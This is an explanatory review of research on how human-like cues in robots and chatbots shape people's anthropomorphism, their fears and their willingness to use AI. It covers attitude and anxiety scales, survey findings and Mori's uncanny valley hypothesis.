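# Fear of human-like AI: how anthropomorphism affects people's willingness to interact with machines

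## What makes a machine seem human

Fear of human-like AI is the unease, and sometimes the moral objection, that some people feel towards machines that look, talk or act like humans or seem to have feelings. Such machines date back at least to the 1960s, when the chatbot ELIZA picked keywords out of what a user typed and turned them into replies like a therapist's. Robot makers later added faces, skin and hands, and for decades researchers who studied people's reactions focused mostly on how human a machine looked. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, broadened the question beyond appearance, because they produce fluent first-person talk without a face.

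### Cues in the machine, inferences in the person

Human-likeness is how closely a machine resembles a person in its looks, voice, language, claimed feelings or independent action. Anthropomorphism occurs when a person attributes human traits, motives or feelings to something that is not human. *Uncanny Valley in Conversation?* (Jang, Lee and Song, 2026) describes human-likeness as observable cues and anthropomorphism as an inference from them, which stronger cues make more likely.

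People can see the same cues in a machine and attribute different qualities to it. In *Humanlikeness as design, anthropomorphism as inference*, Phillips and de Visser (2026) describe a robot with two moving eyes on the front of its head that backs away when a person walks up to it. One onlooker may conclude that the robot is frightened, and another that it is politely making room. A third, who knows robot design, may guess that the eyes don't help the robot see and are there to put people at ease, and so may attribute no human quality to it.

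Researchers have not clearly separated a robot's human-like design from the human qualities people attribute to it. Axelsson and Shevlin (2026), in *Disambiguating Anthropomorphism and Anthropomimesis in Human-Robot Interaction*, cite a review of 57 studies that found seven definitions of anthropomorphism, though the most common practice was to give no definition. Some researchers use the word for the robot's shape. As a result, if people trust an "anthropomorphic" robot more, a reader cannot tell whether the cause is the shape of its face or the feelings people read into that face.

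Phillips and de Visser count a feature as human-like only if a designer meant it to mimic a human. This definition suits a robot's head better than a chatbot. Akbulut, Weidinger and colleagues explain in *All Too Human?* (2024) that developers rarely program such cues into a language model. The cues come from training on text that humans wrote, much of it first-person accounts of human experience. *AI Automatons* (2025) likewise points out that language alone can make a system seem human even when nobody intended it. The wider definition, which includes unintended resemblance, is therefore more useful for AI.

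People can perceive a machine as either more human or less human than its cues would suggest. *My Boyfriend is AI* (Pataranutaporn, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1,506 top-ranked posts from a Reddit forum where more than 27,000 members discuss their AI partners. Many posters had started using ChatGPT for a creative project or out of curiosity, not to find a companion, but over months came to see it as a friend and then, for some, a spouse. Because the study sampled the forum's most popular posts, it shows that this happens but not how often. ChatGPT's text interface does provide one cue, human-sounding language, but it lacks nearly everything that robotics had meant by human-likeness.

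People may, on the other hand, treat a lifelike robot much as they treat a ventriloquist's dummy. Clark and Fischer (2022), in *Social robots as depictions of social agents*, propose that people see the raw machinery, interpret it as depicting a character, and then pretend to interact with that character. Someone could thank the robot and laugh at its jokes without attributing any human qualities to the machine itself. Stanford University (2023), where Clark worked, describes the view as controversial, and the paper was published with commentary from other researchers. If the view is even partly right, friendly behaviour towards a machine is poor evidence of what a person believes about it. The same ambiguity appears in the Reddit posts, where one member writes, "I know he's not 'real' but I still love him."

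### Six kinds of cue

Appearance is the most thoroughly studied cue that makes a machine seem human. The ABOT database scores real robots on 16 human-like features of their looks, including details such as eyelashes. Combinations of face, surface (hair, skin, clothing) and body features predict how human people will find a robot. In research that Phillips and de Visser review, a face was enough for people to credit a robot with feelings, social understanding and a sense of right and wrong, while arms, legs and hands mattered more for the physical abilities people thought it had. Masahiro Mori's uncanny valley hypothesis also concerns appearance. He proposed that people's liking for a figure drops sharply when it looks almost but not fully human.

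A voice also makes machines seem human when they lack a humanlike body. Siri has no body, and Amazon's Echo Dot is a plain geometric object. Akbulut and colleagues report that people feel more emotional trust and a stronger sense of company with a realistic voice than with a synthetic one. People also apply gender stereotypes to assistants that sound female.

Small details of conversational style can make a machine seem more human. In *Imperfectly Human*, a set of experiments with 3,399 participants in total, customer service agents who made a typing error and then corrected it seemed more human and more helpful than agents who made no error or left one uncorrected. Turn-taking may matter even without words. *The Double-Edged Sword of Anthropomorphism in LLMs* describes an experiment in which infants of 12 to 13 months watched an adult talk to a box covered in brown fur, which beeped back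 in turn. Across a series of such studies, the ability to converse was among the most reliable cues that led infants to see something as an agent.

Claims to have feelings are a more recent cue, at least in spontaneous conversation. In 2022 a Google engineer said that LaMDA, the company's conversational model, had become sentient after it produced text about a fear of being switched off. Jang and colleagues treat such talk as a verbal sign, weak or strong, of an inner life. Experimenters have since varied it to see when it attracts or unsettles people.

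Personality overlaps with style but lasts longer. Users perceived a consistent character in early voice assistants, even though developers had written the jokes and playfulness by hand. Independent action can make a machine seem human even without a face, a character or conversation. *Rethinking personhood and agency* notes that a self-driving car appears to deliberate about its route.

The effect of a human-like cue depends on which other cues accompany it. *Texting with Human-like Conversational Agents* found that nonverbal cues alone made a chatbot seem less human, but made it seem more human when combined with verbal cues or signs of a human identity. The task and the user's tendency to anthropomorphise also mattered.

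For text-based systems, the most detailed account of what people perceive comes from Ischen, Wang and Smit (2026), in *The right kind of human-like*. Using the responses of 373 participants, they separate three dimensions:

| Dimension | What the indirect measures cover |
|---|---|
| Appearance | a global impression; specific human-like features |
| Capacity | feeling and desiring; communicating; choosing; thinking |
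| Personality | competence; warmth; morality |

These are perceptions, so in the vocabulary above they count as anthropomorphism, though the paper uses the term human-likeness. The study also distinguishes direct questions about humanness from indirect questions about attributes like those in the table, and recommends using both. Someone can find a chatbot warm without thinking it is anything like a human being, and a questionnaire with only one kind of question won't show this.

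### Agency and experience

The capacities in the middle row have a longer history in psychology, where they are studied as mind perception, the judgement that something has a mind. The standard account comes from a survey by Heather Gray, Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner, summarised in Harvard University's *What does it mean to have a mind?* (2007). More than 2,000 people rated 13 characters, including a baby, a frog, a dead woman, God and a sociable robot, on capacities ranging from hunger and fear to self-control and memory. The ratings fell along two dimensions. Agency is the capacity to plan, decide and control oneself, and experience is the capacity to feel things such as pain, fear or joy.

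People don't always see agency and experience together in an entity. Respondents rated a baby high on experience and low on agency, and God the reverse. They rated ordinary adults highest on both and saw neither in a dead woman. Kurt Gray thinks the distinction matters morally, because people hold a being responsible if they see agency in it and feel that it has rights if they see experience.

People typically attribute some agency to machines but very little experience. According to Jang and colleagues, attributing agency to a machine doesn't contradict what people believe about machines, because they build them to plan, calculate and carry out tasks. But people regard feeling as part of what defines a human and as something that machines fundamentally lack. *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors* reports that people see moderate agency and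 minimal experience in current chatbots such as ChatGPT, and more agency in them than in Amazon's Alexa. People attribute slightly more experience to Replika, a companion app that emphasizes emotional expression.

People attribute agency to machines more readily than experience, but less readily than they attribute it to other people. *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions* (Zhou, Corbett and colleagues, 2025) pooled 146 studies comparing an artificial partner with a human partner who performed equally well, and found that people attributed clearly less agency to the artificial one. People also don't entirely deny that machines have experience. According to *Attribution of consciousness to non-human animals*, one survey found that most US participants ascribed at least some conscious experience to language models, and those more familiar with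 AI ascribed more. This may be compatible with findings of minimal experience, since a low rating above zero counts as "some" in one study and "minimal" in another. Ratings also depend on the kind of machine people picture. Respondents in *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024) saw less mind in language models than in "robots/AIs" in general.

### Why people anthropomorphise

The leading explanation is the three-factor theory that Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo published in 2007. One factor is knowledge. People know what it is like to be human and know a great deal about other humans, so this knowledge comes to mind most easily when they guess what is going on inside something else. Chicago Booth's *Are you looking at me* gives Epley's explanation that eyes or a voice on an object can trigger the idea of a human, which then brings to mind the rest of what a person knows about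 humans.

The other two factors are motives, which *Anthropomorphizing Technology*, a review of the field, calls effectance motivation and sociality motivation. Effectance is the wish to understand and deal competently with one's surroundings, and an unpredictable machine is easier to deal with if people suppose that it wants something. Sociality is the wish for contact with others. Akbulut and colleagues cite an experiment in which participants saw a vaguely humanoid robot as markedly more human-like after researchers made them more aware of their own loneliness.

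The theory explains well why people respond so differently to the same machine. It fits the forum of AI partners only loosely, because some members insist that they are not lonely and list a family, hobbies and a job. But loneliness is a contributing condition in the theory, not a requirement, and people who expect mockery have a reason to present themselves as well connected. The theory also explains only when people see something human in a machine, not whether they then feel affection or alarm.

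In the 1990s, Clifford Nass and colleagues found that people followed social rules with computers. People were polite to the computers and applied gender stereotypes to them, even though they knew they were dealing with machines. The idea became known as "computers are social actors" (CASA), and much of the design of chatbots and robots is based on it.

Later research only partly supports the CASA theory, which holds that people apply social rules to computers. *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers* reports the first direct replication of the politeness experiment, which tests whether people soften their reviews of a computer's performance as they might to spare a person's feelings, and found that they did not. It suggests that the effect occurs with emerging technology and wears off as people get used to a device. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with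 LLMs* predicts that the effect will hold for chatbots, which are newer and give richer social signals than desktop computers, but does not test this. The pooled studies of Zhou and colleagues suggest that people apply only some social rules to machines. Participants shared less money with artificial partners than with human ones and felt less moral obligation to them, but their trust and satisfaction with the interaction were about the same.

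### Conversational systems and AI agents at the end of 2026

A conversational system is an AI system that people talk or write to. At the end of 2026, most are language models used through a chat window or by voice, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. Others include voice assistants like Siri and Alexa and companion services like Replika and Character.ai. Fluent language is the main cue that makes these systems seem human. They also have a name and a manner, speak in the first person, and often have a human-sounding voice. Companion services rely most on personality and emotion, and some systems add a picture or a moving figure.

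An AI agent carries out tasks over several steps with some independence, for instance by writing and testing a program or working through a series of websites. Its strongest human cue is independent action. It may have no face or voice and may say little until the work is done, so it would score low on most measures that robotics researchers devised, but it gives people more reason to see agency in it than a chatty companion does. Agents and companions overlap, since the same language model often does both jobs. Robots are no longer a separate category either. *From robots to chatbots* (2025) mentions that Pepper, a humanoid robot, can now converse through ChatGPT.

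The word "agent" can mislead readers of older research. Zhou and colleagues use it for any artificial partner, including scripted programs and machines operated by a hidden person, and their studies date from 2003 to 2024. Their results apply far more to conversation and games with machines than to delegating a day's work to one.

### Willingness, use and continued use

Willingness to interact is a person's stated readiness to use or work with a system. Researchers usually measure it with a questionnaire, sometimes after a few minutes' contact with the system and sometimes after only a written description. Actual use is what people do, and continued use is whether they keep coming back. Where they can, Zhou and colleagues analyse the intention to interact again separately from behaviour, and the trust people report separately from the trust they act on, such as by taking a risk on a partner's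 word.

Even figures for actual use can mislead. Replika had more than 30 million registered users by August 2024, but that figure counts sign-ups rather than regular use. People can also keep using a chatbot for reasons that no early questionnaire would reveal. One member of the Reddit forum opened a ChatGPT account only "to see what all the fuss was about" and ended up with a companion called Edgar Bloom. When OpenAI moved its users from GPT-4o to GPT-5, members wrote of grief, and one reported applying for a 13-hour work shift to pay for access to the old model. Ratings and use can differ without attachment, as when someone rates a chatbot as eerie but uses it every day because an employer requires it.

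## Fear of human-like AI and general concern about AI

People avoid AI systems for reasons that may be unrelated to how human the systems seem. One person refuses to use a chatbot because it sounds too human, and another because the company behind it collects personal data. Researchers can't tell these reasons apart from a survey that records only the refusal, so they need to distinguish clearly between fear of human-like AI and general concern about AI.

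### Telling the two attitudes apart

General concern about AI is worry about its effects on jobs, privacy, safety or society, whether or not the system resembles a person. Fear of human-like AI is unease about the resemblance itself or a moral objection to it.

One can usually distinguish fear of human-like AI from general concern about AI by imagining that the system loses its human-like features but goes on doing exactly what it does now. If the person's reaction would disappear, it is fear of human-like AI, and if it would remain, it is general concern.

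People can have general concern about AI without fearing human-like AI. For example, a translator may expect AI to take her job but happily chat with a bot in the evenings. Removing the bot's name, jokes and friendly manner wouldn't reduce her worry, because a plain program can translate just as cheaply. Her worry is therefore no reason to expect that she will stop chatting, and her enjoyment of the bot doesn't show that she is relaxed about AI.

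A person can support AI in general but dislike AI that seems human. A factory manager, for example, may welcome AI that schedules maintenance and spots faulty parts, but recoil when a chatbot tells him it is sad. He would readily use the chatbot if it gave the same answers without mentioning sadness. An opinion poll on whether AI does more good than harm would count him as a supporter but would not measure his aversion to chatbots that claim to have feelings.

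Some people have concerns about both human-like AI and AI in general. A retired nurse may think it wrong to sell lonely people a companion that claims to love them, and also fear that hospitals will use AI as an excuse to cut staff. She would stop objecting to the companion if it didn't claim to love people, but she would still fear for hospital jobs, because hospitals can replace staff with software that doesn't seem human.

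The thought experiment gives a mixed answer when a harm depends on AI's resemblance to humans. Someone may dislike a warm, chatty assistant because people confide in it and the company keeps what they say. That is a worry about privacy, yet it would shrink if the assistant sounded like a machine. Independent action is similarly hard to classify, because it can make an AI agent seem human and also lets the agent do damage before anyone notices. A person who dislikes agents that act alone may be reacting to an apparent human will, or only to the possible damage.

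### The Negative Attitudes toward Robots Scale

Researchers mostly study these attitudes with questionnaires. One of the most widely used, the Negative Attitudes toward Robots Scale, predates ChatGPT by well over a decade. Tatsuya Nomura and colleagues in Japan developed it for robots that talk with people in daily life. According to *Measurement of negative attitudes toward robots* (Kato, Kanda and colleagues, 2006), they wanted to measure attitudes and emotions that may keep people from interacting with such robots. Syrdal, Dautenhahn and colleagues report that the developers started from what people wrote, in their own words, about their anxieties towards robots.

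The original scale has 14 statements in three subscales, which measure negative attitudes towards interacting with robots, towards their social influence, and towards emotions when interacting with them. These subscales don't match the distinction between fear of human-like AI and general concern. The social-influence subscale, for example, covers unease at robots that really have emotions, but also worry about depending too much on robots and about their effect on children. The factory manager and the translator could get the same score on it for different reasons.

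Researchers in Europe did not reproduce the three subscales. When Syrdal's group gave an English version to British students and university staff, they had to remove three statements and still found a different grouping. A Portuguese team ran four studies and arrived at two subscales, one on interaction with robots and the other on robots with human traits. *Polish Version of the Negative Attitude Toward Robots Scale* (Pochwatko, Giger and colleagues, 2015) reports much the same division in Poland.

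The Polish team surveyed 213 people, 49 of them professionals who mostly worked in robotics. Each person first watched a short film of one of three robots: the wheeled Care-o-bot, the small walking ASIMO, or Actroid, which its makers modelled on a young woman. All three had the same recorded female voice. The researchers used factor analysis, which groups statements that people tend to answer alike. A statement's loading on a group, usually between 0 and 1, measures how closely it fits that group.

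The human-traits subscale has five statements. The table lists a paraphrase of each, its loading, and the subscale the statement belonged to in Japan.

| Statement, paraphrased | Loading | Original subscale | Kind of machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| I'd be uneasy if robots really had emotions | 0.718 | Social influence | Imagined |
| If robots came alive, something bad might happen | 0.545 | Social influence | Imagined |
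| I could befriend a robot that had emotions | 0.809 | Emotions | Imagined |
| Robots with emotions would put me at ease | 0.870 | Emotions | Imagined |
| I hate the thought of robots or AI judging things | 0.490 | Interaction | Existing |

Four of the five statements therefore concern robots that are alive or have real emotions. Only the statement about judgements clearly applies to the systems people use now, and it has the weakest loading of the five. It also need not involve human-likeness, since a bank's credit-scoring program makes judgements without resembling a person.

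This matters when researchers apply the subscale to chatbots. The factory manager may recoil from a chatbot's sadness because he thinks it is fake, yet feel calm about a future robot with real emotions. Another person may dread such a robot but enjoy talking to a chatbot because she is certain it feels nothing. In answering the first four statements, people predict how they would feel towards a machine they have never met.

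The film results also suggest that the human-traits subscale does not capture an immediate reaction to human-likeness, because watching Actroid did not raise negative scores. Among the non-professionals, the robot they had watched made no reliable difference to their scores. The professionals were more favourable after watching the more human-like robots, but only about 16 of them watched each of the three films, and the robots differed in much besides human-likeness.

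The interaction subscale doesn't measure general concern either, since most of its seven statements describe awkwardness, such as nervousness at standing in front of a robot or operating one while others watch. Only two, one on dependence and one on children, are about wider effects. Another statement, about feeling relaxed while talking with robots, loaded on both subscales (0.568 on interaction and 0.454 on human traits). The Polish team counted it under interaction and the Portuguese team under human traits. This overlap is awkward for research on chatbots, because talking is the main thing people do with them.

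The original scale's clearest statement of general concern, that robots will dominate society in the future, dropped out in Poland, where it formed a group of its own. Pochwatko and colleagues suspect a cultural cause, because Japanese people have had more contact with robots and may have a more complex idea of their role in society. Another possible explanation is that worry about society is separate from the attitudes the two subscales measure, but a single statement is too little evidence to establish that.

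### The AI Anxiety Scale

A later questionnaire, introduced in Wang and Wang's *Development and validation of an artificial intelligence anxiety scale* (2022), does measure job fears and fear of humanoid AI separately. The paper's abstract opens with the possibility that millions of people may have to change careers or improve their skills. The scale has 21 statements, rated from 1 to 7 and grouped into four factors. *Artificial intelligence literacy, artificial intelligence anxiety, and career optimism*, a study of music students, gives the number of statements in each factor, and *AI anxiety and AI dependence among undergraduates* gives an example statement for each.

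| Factor | Statements | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Learning | 8 | "Learning to use AI techniques/products makes me anxious" |
| Job replacement | 6 | "I am afraid that AI techniques/products will replace someone's job" |
| Sociotechnical blindness | 4 | "I am afraid that an AI technique/product may make us dependent" |
| AI configuration | 3 | "I find humanoid AI techniques/products scary" |

Job replacement is the clearest example of general concern about AI, and AI configuration is the closest to fear of human-like AI. Learning anxiety is neither, since it is worry about one's own ability to master the technology. Sociotechnical blindness is harder to classify. It means forgetting that AI always works together with people and institutions, and so imagining that it runs itself. A person who thinks this way may see a company's product as an independent actor, which is close to anthropomorphism,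 although the example in the table is about dependence.

The total score is a poor measure of fear of human-like AI. If the translator gives the highest rating to all six statements about jobs and the lowest to everything else, she scores 57 out of 147. If the factory manager does the same with the three configuration statements, he scores 39, however much he fears human-like AI. The word "humanoid" may lower his score further, because it suggests a robot with a body and he is troubled by a chatbot.

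The name "AI configuration" has also caused confusion. *Digital Self-Efficacy, AI Anxiety, Academic Burnout*, a study of nursing students, describes this factor as concern that AI systems will fail or malfunction, and assigns it four statements and sociotechnical blindness three. *Artificial Intelligence*, a study of oncology nurses, links malfunction to sociotechnical blindness and places humanoid AI under configuration, as most users of the scale do. The nursing-student study has probably swapped the two factors. Anyone comparing results for "configuration anxiety" across studies therefore has to check which fear the label refers to in each one.

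#### Which anxieties predicted negative attitudes

The best-known evidence that fear of humanoid AI matters for wider attitudes toward AI comes from Turkey. In *The Roles of Personality Traits, AI Anxiety, and Demographic Factors*, Kaya, Aydin and colleagues (2022) gave 350 people the AI Anxiety Scale, a short personality test and the General Attitudes toward Artificial Intelligence Scale, which has 12 statements about AI's benefits and eight about its drawbacks. The participants were mostly students or civil servants, 74% were women, and their average age was 24.

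The researchers reverse-scored the eight statements about drawbacks, so a high score on "negative attitudes" means that a person is more forgiving of AI's faults. The two main results, negative coefficients for configuration anxiety (β = −0.379) and learning anxiety (β = −0.211), therefore mean that greater anxiety went with harsher judgements of AI. If two people match on everything else in the analysis but one is a standard deviation higher in configuration anxiety, that person should be about 0.38 standard deviations less forgiving.

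Even specialists have misread this scoring. In the same analysis, agreeable people were more forgiving (β = 0.120), but Juranek and Pochwatko (2026), in *Measurement of General Attitude Toward AI and its Relationship with AI Anxiety*, cite the study as evidence that agreeable people had more negative attitudes.

The Polish robot scale may have a similar problem. In a 2015 paper, people who believed more strongly in human uniqueness scored lower on both subscales of negative attitudes, with correlations of −0.39 and −0.48. In 2026, Juranek and Pochwatko found positive correlations of 0.47 and 0.49. The sizes are so similar that the two papers probably scored the answers in opposite directions.

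In the Turkish study, people with more job anxiety tended to be less forgiving of AI's drawbacks (a correlation of −0.249), but job anxiety was no longer a detectable predictor of forgiveness once the researchers accounted for the other anxieties. They suggest that students and civil servants may feel that AI is unlikely to replace them. Another possible explanation is that the anxieties overlap, because a regression measures only what each predictor adds to the others. Job fears may still matter, especially among people whose jobs are at risk.

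The same study gives some evidence that the factory manager's attitude is a distinct type. Configuration anxiety predicted harsher views of AI's drawbacks but, in the study's final analysis, not a lower opinion of its benefits. Learning anxiety predicted both. A person can apparently dislike the thought of humanoid AI and still appreciate what AI is good for.

But the anxiety and attitude questionnaires both ask people how they feel about AI, so some connection is unsurprising, and a single survey can't establish which came first. The four anxiety factors did raise the share of variation the analysis explained by 20 percentage points, compared with 8 for personality and 4 for demographic characteristics. Kaya and colleagues also note that humanoid robots were not widespread in Turkey and that people may have got their ideas from the media. The journal received the paper in August 2022, a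 few months before ChatGPT came out, so these respondents were very unlikely to be thinking of a chatbot that writes like a friend.

### Threats and several kinds of fear

Some researchers study what people think AI might do to them, regardless of how human-like it is. *The Threats of Artificial Intelligence Scale (TAI)* (Kieslich, Lünich and Marcinkowski, 2020) distinguishes perceiving a threat from feeling fear. People perceive a threat when they judge that something could cause harm, and fear may follow, especially if they see no good way to cope. In the paper's example, an AI system decides on a loan, and the applicant is unlikely to fear the computer but may well fear the consequences of being refused.

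Their scale covers four things that AI systems do: recognising patterns, predicting, recommending and deciding. They tested it on 891 people in Germany, using AI in lending, recruitment and medical treatment as examples. Respondents felt less threatened by medical AI in general than by AI that screened applicants for jobs or loans. They felt little threat from a medical system that recognised an illness or recommended a therapy, but were more apprehensive about one that chose the treatment by itself.

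This result is about general concern, since none of the four functions requires a face, a voice or a personality. However, the most threatening function was the most independent one, and independent action is also a human-like cue. As the earlier thought experiment suggests, a rigid formula that refused treatment without any human check would presumably alarm patients too, so the lack of a human check probably matters more here than resemblance to a human decision-maker. The study didn't test this directly.

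Other questionnaires mix the two attitudes through their wording. Kieslich and colleagues criticise an earlier American measure by Liang and Lee, in which people rated their fear of robots that make their own decisions, robots that replace workers, artificial intelligence, and people who trust AI to do work. In a British survey that Kieslich and colleagues cite, a quarter of people treated robots and AI as the same thing. Someone who pictures an android when asked about "artificial intelligence" may express fear of human-like AI in answer to a question about AI in general.

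Pollsters can themselves prompt people to picture AI as human-like. Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen (2025), in *Trust, Experience, and Innovation*, surveyed 1,330 American adults about specific worries over AI, which they first defined as "the ability of computers to learn and act like humans". This short definition is reasonable, but it compares AI with people before the first question.

*What is There to Fear?* (Zhan, Molina and colleagues, 2024) treats fear of artificial consciousness and fear of job replacement as different types of fear of AI. Fear of artificial consciousness is close to fear of human-like AI but not identical to it, because a conscious machine need not look, talk or think like a person, and a machine can look very human without anyone believing that it is conscious.

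A larger set of fears appears in Uğur and Dursun (2025), *The social anatomy of AI anxiety*. Between July and October 2024, these researchers at Sakarya University in Turkey surveyed 1,151 adults with 63 statements adapted from existing scales. The statements fell into nine dimensions:

- general AI anxiety
- technophobia, a broad avoidance or fear of new technology
- technoparanoia, meaning anxiety about surveillance, control or misuse
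- anxiety about interacting with AI
- job-replacement anxiety
- sociotechnical blindness
- fear of a "cybernetic revolt", in which AI dominates people
- confidence in using technology
- willingness to learn about AI

The last two are not fears, and none of the nine is fear of human-likeness. Interaction anxiety comes closest. Its sample statement is about discomfort at interacting with "AI agents", which would cover the factory manager's reaction to the sad chatbot, but also the embarrassment of someone who never knows what to type. Fear of revolt concerns machines with something like ambitions of their own, but what people fear is losing control.

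The nine dimensions were related but distinguishable, with correlations of roughly 0.15 to 0.61. In *The Social Anatomy of AI Anxiety*, a regression accounted for 51% of the variation in general AI anxiety. Technoparanoia and sociotechnical blindness were the strongest positive predictors, and job anxiety contributed less. Since no dimension covers human-likeness, the analysis can't show whether human-likeness would have mattered as much as it did for Kaya and colleagues. The exact figures also deserve some caution because the paper reports 190 degrees of freedom for a standard check on the data, which is the number for 20 statements rather than the 1,953 for 63 statements.

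Stein, Messingschlager and colleagues (2024) instead use a single score, from favourable to unfavourable, in *Attitudes Towards AI*. They argue that one score is easier to interpret than several subscales, and that the four factors of the AI Anxiety Scale are a statistical product that may be useful only for particular purposes. Their 12-statement questionnaire deliberately treats AI as a set of abilities without a body, partly because people's views of digital minds are likely to change once those minds have a visible form. They add that studies of robots rarely show whether people are reacting to a robot's body or to its mind. The questionnaire is therefore a fairly clean measure of general attitude, but it was not designed to detect reactions to a human-like voice or face.

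Most research on public opinion also pays little attention to human-likeness. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 studies, 99 of which dealt with AI in general. It found that people are more supportive where AI seems to help human experts, as in medical diagnosis, and more sceptical where it seems to replace human judgement or threaten civil liberties. The review mentions human-likeness only as one of several technical factors, paired with autonomy.

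### How far the two attitudes overlap

Researchers can tell whether two fears are separate only if they measure both in the same people. Juranek and Pochwatko did this with 332 Polish adults, who completed the AI Anxiety Scale, the robot scale, a test of belief in human uniqueness and a Polish version of Stein and colleagues' questionnaire. The correlations for job anxiety and for configuration anxiety are very similar.

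| Correlation with | Job-replacement anxiety | Configuration anxiety |
|---|---|---|
| Negative attitude to interacting with robots | 0.68 | 0.78 |
| Negative attitude to robots with human traits | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| Belief in human uniqueness | 0.29 | 0.41 |
| Favourable attitude to AI in general | −0.60 | −0.64 |

Configuration anxiety, the fear of humanoid AI, also had a correlation of 0.77 with job anxiety, so the two measures share about 59% of their variation (the square of the correlation). Configuration anxiety shares only about 34% with negative attitudes to robots with human traits such as emotions, although both measures are supposed to capture discomfort with human-like machines.

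The two robot subscales also overlap, with a correlation of 0.71 in this sample. In *Identifying Barriers Hindering the Acceptance of Generative AI as a Work Associate*, Sikorski, Łukasik and colleagues (2025) replaced "robot" with "artificial intelligence" and found a correlation of 0.66 among Polish students.

One possible explanation for these numbers is that many people dislike AI in general, which affects their answers to every question about it. People like the translator and the factory manager would then exist but be uncommon, and the retired nurse, who objects on both counts, would be closer to the typical worried person. The best evidence in the table that the two fears differ is that belief in human uniqueness is more closely associated with configuration anxiety than with job anxiety. This is consistent with the idea that fear of humanoid AI is partly about what makes people special.

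The data may also be too noisy to separate the fears. Juranek and Pochwatko started with 494 people and excluded about a third for missing answers or failing an attention check. Among participants from one recruitment platform, 42% failed the check. The average person answered more than 50 questions in less than seven minutes, or roughly eight seconds each. Someone who ticks the same box throughout will get similar scores on every scale whose statements are worded in the same direction. All four of the sample statements from the AI Anxiety Scale express anxiety, whereas two of the five human-traits statements are favourable to robots. Careless answers could therefore strengthen the correlations among the AI Anxiety Scale's factors and weaken their correlations with the human-traits subscale.

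In the Turkish regression, configuration anxiety predicted attitudes and job anxiety did not, which looks more like evidence for separate fears. But a strong overlap between the two anxieties could produce the same result, because a regression can attribute most of their shared effect to the slightly stronger predictor. On the present evidence, fear of human-like AI and general concern about AI are about different things but tend to occur in the same people.

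### Concern among people who use AI

General concern about AI has not kept people from using it. Before chatbots became popular, this was partly because people didn't always know they were using it. A 2018 report cited by Kaya and colleagues found that 85% of Americans used at least one AI-powered technology. At about the same time, roughly a quarter of Americans had a heightened fear of autonomous robots and AI, as measured by Liang and Lee. Many people must have been in both groups, but someone who gets film recommendations or filtered email has not chosen to interact with AI.

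People who open a chatbot know what they are using. In a 2024 Microsoft and LinkedIn survey cited by Sikorski and colleagues, 75% of knowledge workers worldwide said they used AI at work. But according to polling from the same year, cited by Palm and colleagues, most Americans over 45 used neither chatbots nor AI tools that generate text.

The survey by Uğur and Dursun measured concern about AI and use of it in the same 1,151 people. The 48.5% who used AI were more anxious than those who didn't, scoring between 0.17 and 0.29 of a standard deviation higher on general AI anxiety, technoparanoia and sociotechnical blindness. These differences are small, but they don't fit the common assumption that people fear AI because they haven't tried it.

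The survey can't show why. Using AI may give people a better idea of what it could do to their work or privacy, or people who already worry about AI may take more interest in it and try it sooner. Participants who used AI because of an employer or university would also count as users, even if they were reluctant.

Other studies link experience with more favourable views, and the two findings may be compatible. In the Turkish sample of 350, people who used computers more and knew more about AI rated its benefits more highly but, in the final analysis, were no more forgiving of its drawbacks. People may learn from experience what AI is good for without becoming convinced that it is harmless. Palm and colleagues expected people with more experience of ChatGPT to be less concerned, and found that experience was among the main factors associated with the direction and intensity of concern.

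People's reasons for worrying about AI seem to vary with age and use. *Artificial intelligence anxiety*, a psychiatric review, reports particularly high anxiety among people aged 60 or over and among retirees, and attributes it to unfamiliarity with the technology and low confidence in using it. Young adults who often use generative AI are also increasingly anxious, mostly about job security, career prospects and their ability to compete. Uğur and Dursun found no reliable differences between age groups, so the pattern may not hold everywhere.

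Like the translator, these frequent young users worry about the job market, but that worry doesn't show whether they find a chatbot's manner pleasant, eerie or offensive. In their summary, Uğur and Dursun don't list interaction anxiety, the dimension closest to that question, among the differences between users and non-users.

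## Unease at a near-human appearance or voice

Attitude scales measure people's feelings about humanoid machines in general. Researchers studying the uncanny valley show people a particular face, body or voice and measure their reaction. The results can differ, because someone may find one android unsettling and still think well of robots. This may be why the film of Actroid, the robot modelled on a young woman, did not worsen its Polish viewers' attitudes.

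### Mori's curve

Masahiro Mori, then a robotics professor in Tokyo, published the uncanny valley hypothesis in a 1970 essay in an oil company's magazine. The authorised English translation is Mori (2012), *The Uncanny Valley*. The essay centres on a graph that plots an observer's *shinwakan*, an unusual Japanese word translated as "affinity", against how closely something resembles a human being.

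The curve rises at first. An industrial robot lies near the origin because it has an arm but no face or legs, and people feel hardly anything for it. A toy robot with a face, two arms and two legs lies halfway up the slope because children become attached to such toys.

Affinity then drops below zero, so people are repelled rather than merely indifferent, as they are to factory machinery. Mori's example is a prosthetic hand with wrinkles, veins and fingerprints. Someone who takes it for a real hand and shakes it may be startled by its cold, limp grip.

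Affinity rises again beyond the bottom of the valley. A puppet in traditional Japanese theatre is on this upward slope, because the audience sees it from a distance and becomes absorbed in the play. A healthy person is at the second peak, which is higher than the first.

In Mori's account, movement makes the peaks of affinity higher and the uncanny valley deeper. People warm slightly to an industrial robot whose gripper moves like a human hand, but a prosthetic hand becomes eerier when it starts to move. Speed matters too. One robot at the 1970 World Exposition in Osaka had 29 pairs of artificial muscles in its face, and its smile turned creepy when slowed to half speed.

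Mori based none of this on measurements, and no robot of the time looked like a person. In an interview with Kageki (2012), *An Uncanny Mind*, he traced the idea to his childhood dislike of wax figures and to the electronic prosthetic hands then in development. "The uncanny valley was my intuition," he said. He described it less as a scientific statement than as advice to designers to stop at the first peak and not risk the drop. But according to *No Place for Robots*, a critical reading of the Japanese essay, people have come to treat the hypothesis almost as a natural law.

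### Eeriness, fear and dislike

According to *A review of empirical evidence on different uncanny valley hypotheses* (Kätsyri, Förger and colleagues, 2015), Mori's word for the negative end of the vertical axis, *bukimi*, translates fairly clearly as eeriness. *Shinwakan* is harder to translate, and translators have tried familiarity, likability and affinity. Familiarity causes a logical problem if it means the opposite of novelty. Nothing can be less familiar than something completely new, so the curve could not fall below zero.

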